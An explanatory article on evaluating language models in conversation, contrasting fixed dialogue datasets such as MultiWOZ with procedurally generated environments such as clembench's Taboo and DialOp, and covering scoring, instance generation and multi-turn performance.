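# Procedurally generated dialogue environments and fixed dialogue datasets as tests of language models

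## What are the two ways of testing a language model in conversation?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that have been trained further to follow instructions and answer people. Testers can measure how well such a model converses in two main ways. They can use a fixed dialogue dataset, a collection of recorded or written conversations, with reference answers or labels, that stays the same for every model. Or they can have the model hold a conversation itself in a dialogue environment, a program that gives each speaker some private information, passes messages between them and scores the outcome.

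Either kind of test can serve as a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. The text a model learns from is its training set, and the items researchers keep back for testing are the test set. The two should not overlap. A student who has seen an exam in advance can get full marks from memory, so her teacher can't tell how she would do on a different one. Language models learn from so much text, much of it from the public internet, that a test anyone can download may well be included. Dialogue environments are appealing partly because a program can keep generating new problems.

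### A fixed dialogue dataset: MultiWOZ

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 written conversations between a tourist in Cambridge and a clerk at an information centre. A total of 1,249 crowd workers played the two parts. The tourist asks about hotels, restaurants, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals or the police, and one conversation can cover up to five of these topics.

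Each conversation began with a task. A program picked requirements at random from lists of values, such as areas of the city or price ranges, and turned them into English instructions. In one sample task, the tourist needs a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, for three people for five nights from Monday, and a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area, or a British one if there is none. Some tasks contained requirements that nothing in the database could meet, so that the tourist would have to change plans partway through, as real customers do.

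The worker who played the clerk had a search form connected to a database of places and trains. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz set-up because a person does the job that a machine is meant to do later, which keeps the replies natural. The clerk's entries in the form also recorded what the tourist had asked for so far. Other workers then labelled the clerk's turns by their function, such as giving information about price or offering a booking. Agreement between these labellers was high, at 0.884 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some labels were still wrong, and according to *Where is the context?* (2020), many were corrected by hand in version 2.1.

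For testing, Budzianowski and his co-authors set aside 1,000 conversations in which the tourist's whole task succeeded. Every model gets the same conversations. It might have to work out what the tourist wants at a given point, or write the clerk's next reply, which the tester scores using the record.

### A dialogue environment: Taboo

In the party game Taboo, one player describes a word without using it or certain related words, and the other player tries to guess it. In *clembench*, Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) had language models play this and several other word games, controlled by a program called the Game Master.

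In one episode the target word was "street" and the forbidden words were "road", "asphalt" and "drive". The Game Master gave these words only to the describer. The describer wrote the clue "A place where cars and people share the same space", the Game Master checked it against the rules and passed it on, and the guesser replied "Street". The guesser has up to three guesses, and the score is 100 divided by the number used, so this pair earned 100. A correct second guess would have earned 50, and three wrong guesses would have earned 0. The Game Master also stops any game in which a player breaks the rules. One episode ended immediately because the describer did not start its message with "CLUE:".

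The score is calculated from the target word and the number of guesses, so nobody had to judge how good the clue was or write a reference clue to compare it with.

A conversation like this is based on a decision problem, meaning the options, constraints and preferences that determine how good each possible decision is. In Taboo, the problem consists of a target word, some forbidden words and a limit on guesses. An instance is one such problem with specific values, such as the target word "street", its three forbidden words and a limit of three guesses. Playing an instance once gives one conversation.

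The generator is the part of an environment that fills in the details at random. For Taboo, the *clembench* team started from a list of English words with their frequencies on the web, removed those that occur fewer than five times per million words, and sorted the rest into three equal groups from rare to common. They drew 20 target words from each group, then drew three related words for each target from a thesaurus as the forbidden words. The process was only partly automatic, because someone had to check the targets for vulgar words and look for more related words where the thesaurus offered too few.

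A computer's random draws normally come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed and code give the same instance, so other researchers can reproduce a problem exactly, while a different seed will usually give a different problem. For example, TextWorld's *tw-make* command builds small text games about cooking, and one of its settings is a seed for the recipe. The seed fixes only the problem, so the conversation can still vary. The same two players given the word "street" twice may produce different clues, unless the tester also makes the models pick the most likely next word every time, as Chalamalasetti and her co-authors did.

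The "street" episode was an example of self-play, a test in which language models take every role. Self-play is cheap and needs no volunteers, but in a game like Taboo the two players share a score, so a bad result may be the fault of either one.

Taboo's two players are partners in a game, but many practical tests pair an assistant with a customer. In these tests, the tester may use a user simulator, a program that plays the human user. Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, describe a common design in which the simulator starts each conversation with a randomly generated goal that the assistant cannot see. In their example, the simulated user wants three tickets for a Batman film tomorrow and needs to find out the cinema and the starting time. Simulators are older than today's language models, but they are now usually language models themselves.

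### Recorded or live, stored or new

MultiWOZ and Taboo differ in whether the conversation is recorded or live, and in whether the problem behind it comes from a stored collection or is newly drawn. A program drew the MultiWOZ tasks at random too, but they count as a stored collection because it drew them once, before the workers started typing, and they have stayed the same since.

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used one negotiation task for both kinds of test. They asked pairs of people to divide five to seven books, hats and balls between them. Each person saw only their own values for the items. A program drew the values at random under three conditions: the whole pool was worth 10 points to each person, every item was worth something to at least one of them, and some items were worth something to both. It was impossible for both people to get full marks, so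 they had to bargain. The researchers collected 5,808 conversations about 2,236 scenarios and held back 252 of the scenarios for testing. They could measure how well a model predicted the words people had used in them, which is a test on recorded conversation. They also had their models negotiate with another model and with people, in new conversations about the existing scenarios.

Models have also held new conversations about the stored lists in MutualFriends, a dataset collected from pairs of people who each had a private list of friends and had to find the friend they shared. *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset and had its models chat with themselves about the test lists. In *BEDA* (2025), two copies of GPT-3.5 played the game on 1,000 items from the MutualFriends training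 set.

A modern environment may run on stored problems even if every game has a generator. In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) describe a later version of *clembench* whose 14 text games come with a fixed set of 817 instances. They fixed the set so that models tested months apart face the same problems. Such a frozen sample, a set of generated instances that testers store and reuse, is a fixed dataset as far as the problems are concerned. To test a model on newly drawn problems, the tester has to run the generator again. DialOp, a suite of planning conversations by Lin and colleagues (2023), has generators that allow this.

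| | Stored problems | Newly drawn problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded conversation** | The 1,000 MultiWOZ test conversations of Budzianowski and colleagues | Rare, because someone has to produce new transcripts for every test |
| **Live conversation** | The 252 negotiation scenarios of Lewis and colleagues; the 817 game instances of Schlangen and colleagues | Taboo with words drawn for the occasion; DialOp with a new seed |

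*AirDialogue* (Wei, Le and colleagues, 2018) partly fills the top right cell. It describes a simulator that draws a flight-booking problem and writes a conversation about it from templates. A tester could run such a program before each test, though the text is stilted. The same team also released 80,000 booking problems without conversations, which are useful only to someone who wants to hold the conversations live.

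Protection against memorised answers depends largely on whether the problems are newly generated or come from a fixed list. Chalamalasetti and her co-authors argue that a game allows testers to generate instances that are unlikely to be in a model's training text, even if the game itself is described there. That argument applies to problems generated after the model was trained. It is weaker for a published list, even when the test is a conversation, because the training text could have included the problems and good moves for them.

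### Where the environments came from

Three of these projects, *Deal or No Deal?*, MutualFriends and AirDialogue, belong to a first generation in which randomly drawn scenarios gave people something to talk about. MutualFriends varied the length of the friend lists from 5 to 12, the number of facts about each friend, and how evenly those facts were spread, and collected 11,157 conversations. AirDialogue drew 30 flights and a set of travel limits for each of its 402,038 conversations. The right booking follows from these by rule, so a program could check the outcome. A second line of work came from text adventure games. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, wrote a program that builds rooms, objects and a quest from adjustable settings, so that a learning system could practise on a potentially infinite set of games, whereas earlier collections were finite. Its player types commands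 and has nobody to talk to. Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl (2021), in *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation*, added conversation by generating new worlds and quests for LIGHT, a fantasy game whose characters both act and speak. They varied the quests to stop their systems from memorising the sequence of moves that finishes one. All of this work relied on models trained for the specific task. By 2023 a general language model could start playing an unfamiliar game from rules given in its instructions, and *clembench* was among the first of many frameworks to use this ability.

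### Reference, preference and game

Schlangen and his co-authors compare their own method with two established ones. In reference-based evaluation, the tester has a fixed list of tasks and a stored answer for each. MultiWOZ and most school-style exams for language models work this way. In preference-based evaluation, people bring their own requests to a website such as LM Arena, which sends each request to more than one model, and they pick the answer they like best. This captures what people really use the models for, but the tester has no control over which requests come up. The test also has no fixed end, because the ranking gets steadier the longer people keep voting.

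Dialogue-game evaluation is the third kind. The tester chooses the game and the instances, the model converses over several turns, and the rules determine the score. The computing time is known in advance. A model with 70 billion parameters took about six hours to play the 817 instances on two high-end graphics processors. New instances need no reference answers, which removes much of the work of building a dataset, although Taboo still needs new words once the existing ones are used up. Schlangen and his co-authors are promoting a framework for these games, but they present it as a complement to the other two methods. They cite a 2025 comparison by Momentè and colleagues, who found that games distinguished between models more finely than general benchmarks did and recommended using both.

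This division follows the rows of the table and ignores the columns. A game of Taboo counts as dialogue-game evaluation whether its words are published or newly drawn, but only newly drawn words ensure that the model has not seen the list.

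## How does sampling a decision problem produce a new conversation?

In Taboo, a new draw means a new word to describe. In DialOp, a new draw mostly changes numbers, such as how well a reviewer suits a paper, how much a tourist minds travelling, or how important a meeting is. The speakers need to talk because none of them can see all the numbers.

Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) built three tasks on this idea in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*. In Assignment, two conference organisers match reviewers to papers. In Planning, a travel agent helps a tourist choose three places to visit in a city. In Mediation, a travel agent books flights for two friends who live in different cities and want to arrive at about the same time.

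### The problem behind the conversation

All three tasks have the same mathematical form. The options make up a weighted graph, *W*, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges), with a number attached to each. The number, or weight, is how many points the speakers get for including that vertex or edge in their decision, and it can be negative. A decision, *W*′, is any part of the graph that obeys the rules of the task. Its reward is the sum of the weights it contains:

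*R*(*W*′) = Σ *w*(*v*) + Σ *w*(*e*), for all vertices *v* and edges *e* in *W*′

In Planning, the vertices are places and the edges are the journeys between them, so an itinerary gains points for places the tourist likes and loses points for distance. In Assignment, each edge joins a reviewer to a paper, and the points are on the edges. In Mediation, the vertices are flights, and an edge between two friends' flights subtracts more points the further apart their arrival times are.

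The weights themselves come from features and preferences. The features φ(*v*) are a list of numbers that describe a vertex, and the preferences θ are a matching list of how much each feature counts. To get the weight, multiply each feature by its preference and add up the results:

*w*(*v*) = θ · φ(*v*) and *w*(*e*) = θ · φ(*e*)

Suppose a tourist gives 4 points for live music, 2 points for parking and −10 points for each mile of travel. A bar with live music and no parking is worth 4 points, and travelling 0.8 miles to it subtracts 8. In Planning, the tourist knows the preferences and the travel agent knows the features, so neither can calculate these values alone. Both know the rules and that the reward is a sum, so they are missing only numbers. With all the numbers, ordinary optimisation software could find the best decision.

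What a speaker knows at the start is called an observation, *O*. A speaker's behaviour is a policy, π, which gives the probability of each possible next message *m* in view of the observation and everything said so far. For speaker *i* at turn *t*, this is:

π*ᵢ*(*m*ₜ | *O*ᵢ, *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ₋₁)

This formula explains how a new draw can change a whole conversation. New parameters change the observations, so a speaker who uses those observations will say something different. The partner then replies to a different message, with different information of their own, and the differences build up from turn to turn. The formula also explains why a new draw may change little. If a speaker opens every conversation by asking "Do you have any other preferences?", the conversation will stay the same at least until the partner answers.

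Talking takes time and effort, so the speakers' full objective subtracts a cost *C* for each message:

maximise *R*(*W*′) − Σ *C*(*m*ₜ)

The penalty for length means that each speaker has to judge which facts could affect the decision. Otherwise, the travel agent could read out the entire database. In practice, though, DialOp's reward covers only the decision. Lin and colleagues report the length of the conversations separately, in words, and leave readers to weigh it against the reward.

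### Drawing the numbers and starting the chat

To start a conversation, the environment draws an instance of the decision problem and writes out each speaker's share of it as text, for example as a table with blank cells. The speakers then write freely, except that proposals, acceptances and rejections are formal messages. The environment scores each proposal, and the conversation ends when everyone else accepts one. People can play through a web page with a spreadsheet, map or calendar. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) released the code as *The DialOp Environments*. It keeps the generators separate from the text and web versions, so people and models can be given the same instances.

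| Task | What each speaker sees | Decision | Number of possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Each organiser sees a random part of the same score table | One paper for each of 8 reviewers | 40,320 matchings |
| Planning | The tourist sees their own preferences; the agent sees a database of places | Three of 39 places | 9,139 sets, before choosing the order |
| Mediation | Each friend sees their own flights, calendars and the importance of each event; the agent sees both flight lists and both work calendars | One flight for each friend | 900 pairs |

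### Assignment

The generator fills an 8×8 table with scores for how well each reviewer suits each paper. Every score is a random number between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. Each cell then has a 0.4 chance of appearing in the first organiser's table and the same chance of appearing in the second's. On average, about 10 of the 64 cells appear in both tables, 31 in only one, and 23 in neither.

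Real organisers don't have exact scores in their heads, and Lin and colleagues wanted to stop the players from reading numbers to each other. The generator therefore multiplies all the scores in each organiser's table by a separate random number between 1 and 10. Neither organiser knows the multipliers. A score of 300 could be excellent in one table and mediocre in the other, so the players have to make comparisons, such as that one reviewer would be much better than another for a certain paper.

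Two conversations in an earlier version of *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human–AI Collaboration* (2023) show the effect of a new draw. Both have the same eight reviewers and eight papers by name, but the scores differ. In the first conversation, one player had a score of 431 for Ava Li on the paper SWAG and 459 for Daniel Nguyen on GloVe, and suggested both. The partner had strong candidates for other papers, so they had little to disagree about and agreed on the first proposal.

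The second conversation was harder. One player's best candidate for the LLaMA paper was Morgan Reed, with a score of 478, while the partner's was Sofia Patel. Only one reviewer could take the paper, so the players had to find out who would be more useful elsewhere. The first player had a score of 439 for Sofia on the BLEU paper. After much discussion about what to do with reviewers neither of them knew much about, they assigned Sofia to BLEU and Morgan to LLaMA. Both conversations earned the full score of 1, but their final matchings had no pair in common, so a player who had memorised the first answer would have got every reviewer wrong in the second.

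Every score in the table is independent of the others, so knowing how well Ava suits one paper doesn't help predict how well she suits another. This keeps the reasoning simple. Lin and colleagues mention a more realistic alternative in which the scores depend on each reviewer's expertise and each paper's topic. One organiser could then say that Alice is an expert on botany, and the other could infer several scores from that.

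### Planning

The Planning generator starts with a fixed list of 39 restaurants, bars, cafes, sights, parks and shops. For each instance, it shuffles their locations and gives each place new features. These include five from a list of 17, such as parking, live music, type of food and whether it is good for children. Some features apply only to certain places. For example, a park has no type of food.

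A player can therefore learn very little from the names. In one example from the earlier version, Caribbean Corner is "divey", has live music and takeout, and isn't good for groups. In another, it is good for groups, has outdoor seating and costs $150. A model that relied on what it remembered about the restaurant from one instance would give bad advice in the next.

The generator also invents the tourist. It chooses ten preferences from five types:

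- a feature, such as vegan food or a good view
- a particular place or set of places
- a budget
- at least one place of some type, such as a museum
- a short travel distance

Every tourist has a budget and dislikes travelling, but their other preferences vary. The generator leaves out preferences that seem strange, such as wanting a restaurant that doesn't do takeout. Each preference has a random weight, and a template turns the preference into a phrase such as "renting a car so preferably places with parking". In the final version of the task, the tourist sees the phrase and whether the preference is mild or strong, but not the exact weight.

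The tourist does see a breakdown of the score whenever the agent makes a proposal. This stands in for a real person's reaction to a plan, because people often know whether they like an itinerary even if they couldn't have described it beforehand. In one instance, the agent proposed Mad Seoul, Lincoln Park and Atlas Park:

| | First proposal | Accepted itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Mad Seoul (1), Lincoln Park (−3), Atlas Park (7) | Mad Seoul (1), Caribbean Corner (−1), Hindenberg Memorial (−2) |
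| Travel | 1.9 miles (−19) | 0.2 miles (−2) |
| Over budget | −1 | −1 |
| Includes Mad Seoul, as requested | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **−6** | **4** |

The first itinerary had better places, but this tourist lost 10 points for every mile. They rejected it and asked for somewhere closer, rejected another proposal for the same reason, and finally accepted three places very close to each other.

If the generator had drawn a weight of −2 per mile and left everything else the same, the first itinerary would have been worth 9.2 points and the second 5.6. The tourist would have had no reason to complain about the distance, and most of the conversation would not have happened. Changing a single number can therefore change both what the speakers discuss and which decision is best.

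The budget and the wish for at least one museum apply to the whole itinerary rather than to any single place or journey, so they don't quite fit the simple sum of weights. The environment can still score them by checking the complete itinerary.

### Mediation

For Mediation, the generator fills two people's schedules. It goes through three days in half-hour slots from 9 am to 8 pm, and if a slot is free, it adds an event with probability 0.35. Each event lasts 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 hours and has an importance between 1 and 10. Three quarters of the events go in the work calendar, which the agent can see, and the others are private.

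Each friend also gets 30 flights over the three days, with a flight time between 1 and 10 hours. The prices come from a bell curve with a random centre between $50 and $1,000 and a standard deviation equal to the centre. This spread is so wide that many draws fall below $50, and the generator raises those to $50. In an example from the earlier version, which has 23 flights per friend, six of one friend's flights cost exactly $50.

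Two more random weights set how much a high price matters and how many points the friends lose for every three hours between their arrivals. The agent talks to each friend in a separate chat and has to decide whom to ask what.

The agent most needs to learn which events the friends are willing to miss. In the same example, one friend has two half-hour work meetings on 1 June, at 9:30 am and 5:30 pm. They look equally important in the agent's calendar, but the first has an importance of 8 and the second has an importance of 1. If the generator had drawn these values the other way round, the agent would have started with the same information and might have asked the same question, but the friend would have given the opposite answer, and a different flight might have been best.

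### Evidence that the draw changes the talk

These examples show how a draw can affect a conversation, but there are only a few of them. He and colleagues looked for the same effect across their MutualFriends conversations, where a generator had varied the private lists of friends. For instance, almost everyone on one list might prefer mornings, while preferences on another might be evenly mixed.

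When the random settings gave people more friends or more facts to compare, they took longer and wrote more. They also tended to begin with whichever kind of fact the settings had spread most unevenly. This makes sense because if all your friends like mornings, saying so immediately rules out everyone on the other list who doesn't.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) kept the options fixed and changed the people. In its problem, from San Francisco, 10 schools must each start at one of three times, which gives 59,049 possible timetables. Language models played principals, parents and other people with different hidden preferences, and an assistant had to find a timetable that suited them. The schools and possible start times were the same in all of the nearly 3,500 conversations, but a parent worried about one school and a transport coordinator worried about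 costs needed different things from the assistant.

The assistant found the best possible timetable 65% of the time in conversation, but only 17% of the time when it had a single exchange, even though the simulated person tried to explain everything at the start. Part of the gain may come from having several attempts, since a person who sees a bad timetable can say what is wrong with it. But the tourist in Planning also reveals a dislike of travelling this way. When preferences are hidden, a longer opening message doesn't entirely remove the need for conversation.

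### From a decision to a score

Some instances offer more points than others. If the tourist's favourite places are on the same street, even a careless agent may score well. Lin and colleagues therefore convert each decision's total into a reward between 0 and 1 that reflects how good the decision was compared with what was possible.

In Planning and Mediation, they use the best and worst possible decisions as the ends of the scale:

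reward = (points − worst) / (best − worst)

The itinerary worth 4 points in the earlier example earned 0.92 on this scale. In the Mediation example, both friends had to miss meetings and they landed two hours apart. Their individual totals were −6 and −8, but their reward was 1 because no other pair of flights would have suited them better overall.

Assignment uses a simpler formula:

reward = points / best points possible with both organisers' information

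The scores in some cells are hidden from both organisers. The environment counts each of these scores as 50, the average of the range, so nobody gains or loses by guessing.

The formula for Assignment doesn't subtract the value of the worst matching, so the worst matching doesn't score 0. A random matching of eight reviewers is worth about 400 points on average, and a perfect one is worth at most 800, so choosing at random should earn an average reward of roughly 0.5 or more. A reward of 0.6 therefore means something different in Assignment than in Planning, where the worst possible itinerary scores 0.

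### Rejecting instances that need no conversation

If a random table of scores already shows each organiser an excellent reviewer for every paper, they may reach the best matching without learning anything from each other. To avoid this, the Assignment generator calculates the best total the organisers could reach by pooling their information, and the total each would reach alone by filling every blank with 50. It keeps the instance only if the pooled total is at least 1.25 times what either could reach alone. Otherwise, it draws another.

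A smaller version shows how this works. Suppose organisers A and B have two reviewers, Ann and Ben, and two papers, P1 and P2.

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 100, visible to A and B | 95, visible only to A |
| **Ben** | 95, visible only to B | Visible to neither, so it counts as 50 |

There are only two possible matchings. Each organiser can estimate their value by using 50 for anything they can't see:

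| Matching | A's estimate | B's estimate | With pooled information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann–P1 and Ben–P2 | 100 + 50 = 150 | 100 + 50 = 150 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| Ann–P2 and Ben–P1 | 95 + 50 = 145 | 50 + 95 = 145 | 95 + 95 = 190 |

Both organisers would choose the first matching, because they can both see that Ann is perfect for P1. But the second matching is worth 190, 1.27 times the first matching's 150, so the generator keeps this instance. If the organisers settled on the first matching without sharing information, they would score 150/190, or 0.79.

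A could correct their mistake by telling B that Ann is almost as good for P2 as for P1. B could then see that the second matching would give them two strong pairs instead of one strong pair and an unknown. This works even if the random multipliers triple A's scores and multiply B's by seven, because B also has a score for Ann on P1 to compare with. Telling B only that Ann scored 285 for P2 would be misleading.

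If Ann's score for P2 were 20 instead of 95, A would prefer the first matching by 150 to 70, and B would still prefer it by 150 to 145. With their information pooled, the first matching would still be better, by 150 to 115. The ratio would be 1, so the generator would reject the instance. The organisers could still discuss it, but their reward would not show whether they had exchanged any useful information.

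The rule also makes the rewards easier to interpret, because an organiser who relied only on their own table would earn at most 1/1.25, or 0.80. But it doesn't guarantee a long or difficult conversation, since a single message was enough in the example.

Lin and colleagues describe no similar check for Planning or Mediation. In those tasks, the roles divide important information between the participants, but some instances may still need little dialogue. A Mediation agent could propose two cheap flights that land at about the same time and avoid every meeting in the work calendars. If those flights don't conflict with any private events, they could be the best pair, and the agent would receive the full score without asking a question.

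Earlier generators also had rules for what they sampled. He et al. redrew the two people's lists of friends until they had exactly one friend in common, so that there was always one right answer. Lewis et al. restricted the item values so that people had to bargain. DialOp's speakers share a reward and have no reason to bargain, so its rule makes them depend on each other's information.

The Ann and Ben problem resembles an experiment that psychologists call a hidden profile. All members of a group know some facts that favour the wrong choice, and each member also has private facts that point to the right one when the group combines them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns this into a test for groups of language models. In one task, the group must choose an evacuation site. Everyone knows that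 the hill has a blocked footpath and a school with little privacy. The members must share their private facts to discover that water from a dam is about to threaten the bridge to one alternative, and that a massive fire has blocked a supply truck on its way to the tunnel to the other.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 200 tasks like this and then filter them. They kept the 57 tasks that the model got right at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one member's share, before any discussion.

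DialOp can apply its rule by arithmetic, while this filter depends on what is easy or hard for one particular model. A different model might have guessed the answers from partial information, but none of the 15 models tested did much better than the filter allowed. Before discussion, their accuracy with partial information ranged from 8% to 22%. The tasks that passed the filter therefore required the models to share information, and they often failed to do so. Their accuracy after discussion averaged only 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts.

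### Why Lin and colleagues generate instances

Lin and colleagues say that, unlike dialogue tests based on fixed datasets, their approach creates new contexts for conversation by drawing new parameters. They say this would help future researchers study how well models generalise.

One way to do this is to make the problems larger. Going from 8 reviewers and papers to 10 would raise the number of possible matchings from 40,320 to more than 3.6 million, and give the organisers more scores to discuss. Another is to keep the numbers and change the theme, for example by turning the reviewers and papers into nurses and shifts. The underlying problem and its best matching would stay the same, so if a model did well with papers but badly with shifts, the new theme would be the cause.

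The DialOp paper doesn't mention contamination, memorised test items or overfitting. Its comparisons between models and people reuse the same instances to make the results less noisy. The argument that new instances protect a test from leakage comes from other work, including *clembench*. DialOp's generators make it possible to test that argument, but they were built to study how people and models make decisions together.

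## Why is a recorded dialogue a poor yardstick for a new conversation?

DialOp can score any decision because its program holds every weight in the problem. A fixed dialogue dataset such as MultiWOZ contains only a record of what two people wrote to each other, so a tester has to score a model by comparing it with those people.

### Scoring against the record

A test of a model as the MultiWOZ clerk usually goes like this:

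1. Give the model the tourist's first recorded message.
2. Compare the model's reply with the clerk's recorded reply.
3. Give the model the tourist's next recorded message, whatever the model has just said.
4. Carry on to the end of the record and average the results.

The usual measure for step 2 is word overlap, and the best-known formula for it is BLEU, from machine translation. BLEU takes the share of words in the model's reply that also appear in the recorded reply, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the reply is too short. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 recent papers on open-ended chatbots and found BLEU in 14 of them.

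Testers also use slot labels. A slot is a blank such as area or price range, and the model has to fill in the right value after each of the tourist's messages. Finally, they can score the whole conversation. The inform rate is the share of conversations in which the model offered a place that met the tourist's requirements. The success rate is the share in which the model also gave every detail the tourist asked for, such as a postcode.

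### A hotel booking

Suppose a tourist writes, "I need a moderately priced hotel for two nights." In the record, the clerk answers, "I have three hotels in that price range. Which area would you prefer?" and the tourist says, "The north, please." Here are two replies that a model might give to the first message:

| Model's reply | Is it any good? | Words in common with the record | BLEU (out of 100) |
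|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly. What day will you arrive, and how many people are staying?" | Yes, the clerk needs both facts to make a booking | 1 of 12 | 0 |
| "I have thirty hotels in that price range. Which area would you prefer?" | No, there are only three | 12 of 13 | 79 |

The useful reply scores zero because it shares no two consecutive words with the recorded reply, while the false reply differs from the recorded one by a single word.

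After the model's useful reply, the tester gives it the next recorded message, "The north, please", which answers a question the model never asked and neither of the two it did. If the model asks about the date again, it will probably move further from the record. The success rate can also fall, because later in the record the tourist may ask for the phone number of a hotel that the human clerk recommended but the model never mentioned.

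Slot labels transfer better to a new conversation. The tourist wants a moderately priced place in the north however the clerk phrases the questions, so there is one right answer. But the labels only measure whether the model understood the tourist, and a clerk also has to decide what to say next.

A recorded dialogue usually contains only one of the many valid replies to a message. The model's replies also can't change what the other speaker says next, because those messages are already written, so a good question gets no answer and a confusing one does no harm.

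Testers can partly remedy these faults. They can ask people to judge the replies, which deals with the first fault. They can also use teacher forcing, which means replacing each of the model's replies with the correct one before moving on, so that the next recorded message always fits. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that can see and hear, tried this and found that scores could improve, though not always by much. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of models that call software functions during a conversation, warns that teacher forcing may inflate scores on later turns, since the correct replies show the model what a good one looks like. Teacher forcing also worsens the second fault, because nothing the model says affects what follows.

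### Scoring the decision instead

An environment could let the model finish the booking and score the hotel it chooses. Suppose the three hotels are worth 10, 8 and 2 points to this tourist. On DialOp's scale for Planning, booking the 8-point hotel earns (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. The model can ask about the date or the area first, in any wording, because there is no reference reply to match. If its questions don't reveal that the tourist cares about the area, it may book the worst hotel and earn 0.

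*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human–AI Collaboration* points out that this reward is also more informative than a success rate. If all three hotels meet the tourist's basic requirements, a success rate counts any of them as a success, while the reward separates a nearly perfect choice from a poor one.

But the environment can calculate the reward only because it generated the tourist and assigned point values to the tourist's preferences, which a real tourist's preferences don't have. The reward also leaves out anything that doesn't affect the decision, such as whether the clerk was polite.

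### Early evidence from live conversations

Researchers noticed the second fault before today's language models existed. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of having people evaluate chatbots. In a static test, people read part of a recorded conversation and picked the better of two new replies, each from a different bot. In an interactive test, they chatted with a bot for at least three turns and then rated it.

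One of the bots apologised when someone called it weird, which looks reasonable as a single reply. In a live chat, it also apologised to someone who was feeling sad, said it didn't want to know, and apologised again when they called it weird. A person who saw only one reply couldn't have known that the bot apologised for everything.

The researchers were testing a change meant to help the bots follow emotion and meaning. In the static test, between 27% and 39% of the judgements were ties, and agreement between judges was 0.176 for bots trained on film scripts and 0.120 for bots trained on Reddit, far below the 0.884 among MultiWOZ labellers. The 565 interactive ratings showed a clear improvement. However, the static judges compared pairs of replies while the interactive raters scored whole chats, so some of the difference may come from the questions they were asked.

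Interactive tests were still rare. Of the 20 papers Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 used static human judgements and only two had people talk to the system.

In *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) found the same mismatches in MultiWOZ itself as in the hotel example. In one conversation, the tourist wanted a taxi and the model asked where the journey would start, but the next recorded message gave an arrival time. The best of their three systems had an average BLEU score of 19.47, yet 4,686 of its 7,372 replies (64%) scored below 1 because they had almost nothing in common with the record. The average was higher because other replies happened to match it.

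They then replaced the recorded tourist with a user simulator that had the same goals but responded to what the system said:

| System | Success rate with recorded tourist | Success rate with simulated tourist |
|---|---|---|
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% |

All three systems did better, and UBAR overtook MTTOD. Its lead was only one point, or ten conversations in a thousand, so the new ranking could be due to chance. The inform rate rose for UBAR but fell slightly for the other two. This suggests that the systems could usually find a suitable place already, and gained mainly because the tourist asked for details at a sensible moment.

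Cheng and colleagues blame the old scores on the mismatch. But their simulator had learned from MultiWOZ conversations, as the systems had, and it may have been easier to talk to than a person. They also showed that a success rate can mislead. When they trained MTTOD and the simulator together to succeed more often, the success rate reached 97.1%, but some of the replies got worse. One was "Cote is cb21uf", which gives a restaurant's name and postcode. It contained the details that counted towards success, and BLEU, which would have penalised the wording, was no longer used.

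### The same task in one message or several

The MultiWOZ systems did better in live conversation. Modern language models often do worse, because live conversation gives them a chance to confuse themselves.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 tasks, each normally given to a model in a single message, into small facts. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The answer is five hours, because eight melt every hour, leaving 12. A simulated user began with the question and then revealed at most one fact per message. A model that hasn't yet been given the melting rate might answer three hours, and would then have to abandon that answer when the user reveals it.

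The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, repeating each task ten times. Performance was 39% lower on average when the models got the facts over several turns than when they got everything at once. Rewording explained little of the drop, since models given all the reworded facts as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance. The models' best results were only 16% lower, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early and then stick with that answer.

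A test on recorded dialogues with teacher forcing can't reveal this weakness. The record has a sensible reply where the model would have said "three hours", so the model never has to recover from its own mistake.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on four of the six tasks with newer models and put the facts in a logical order. GPT-5.2's score fell from over 90% to 48.5%. They attributed the drop to the conversation rather than the model's ability, partly because the simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption. A real person who heard "three hours" might say that the snowballs were melting. When a second model rewrote the whole conversation as one clear request, GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%, recovering a little over half of the loss.

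Liu and colleagues also argue that the conversation lacks information the model needs. Missing information can't fully explain the drop, because the user has revealed every fact by the last message, and the models in the original study did nearly as well when given the same facts in a list.

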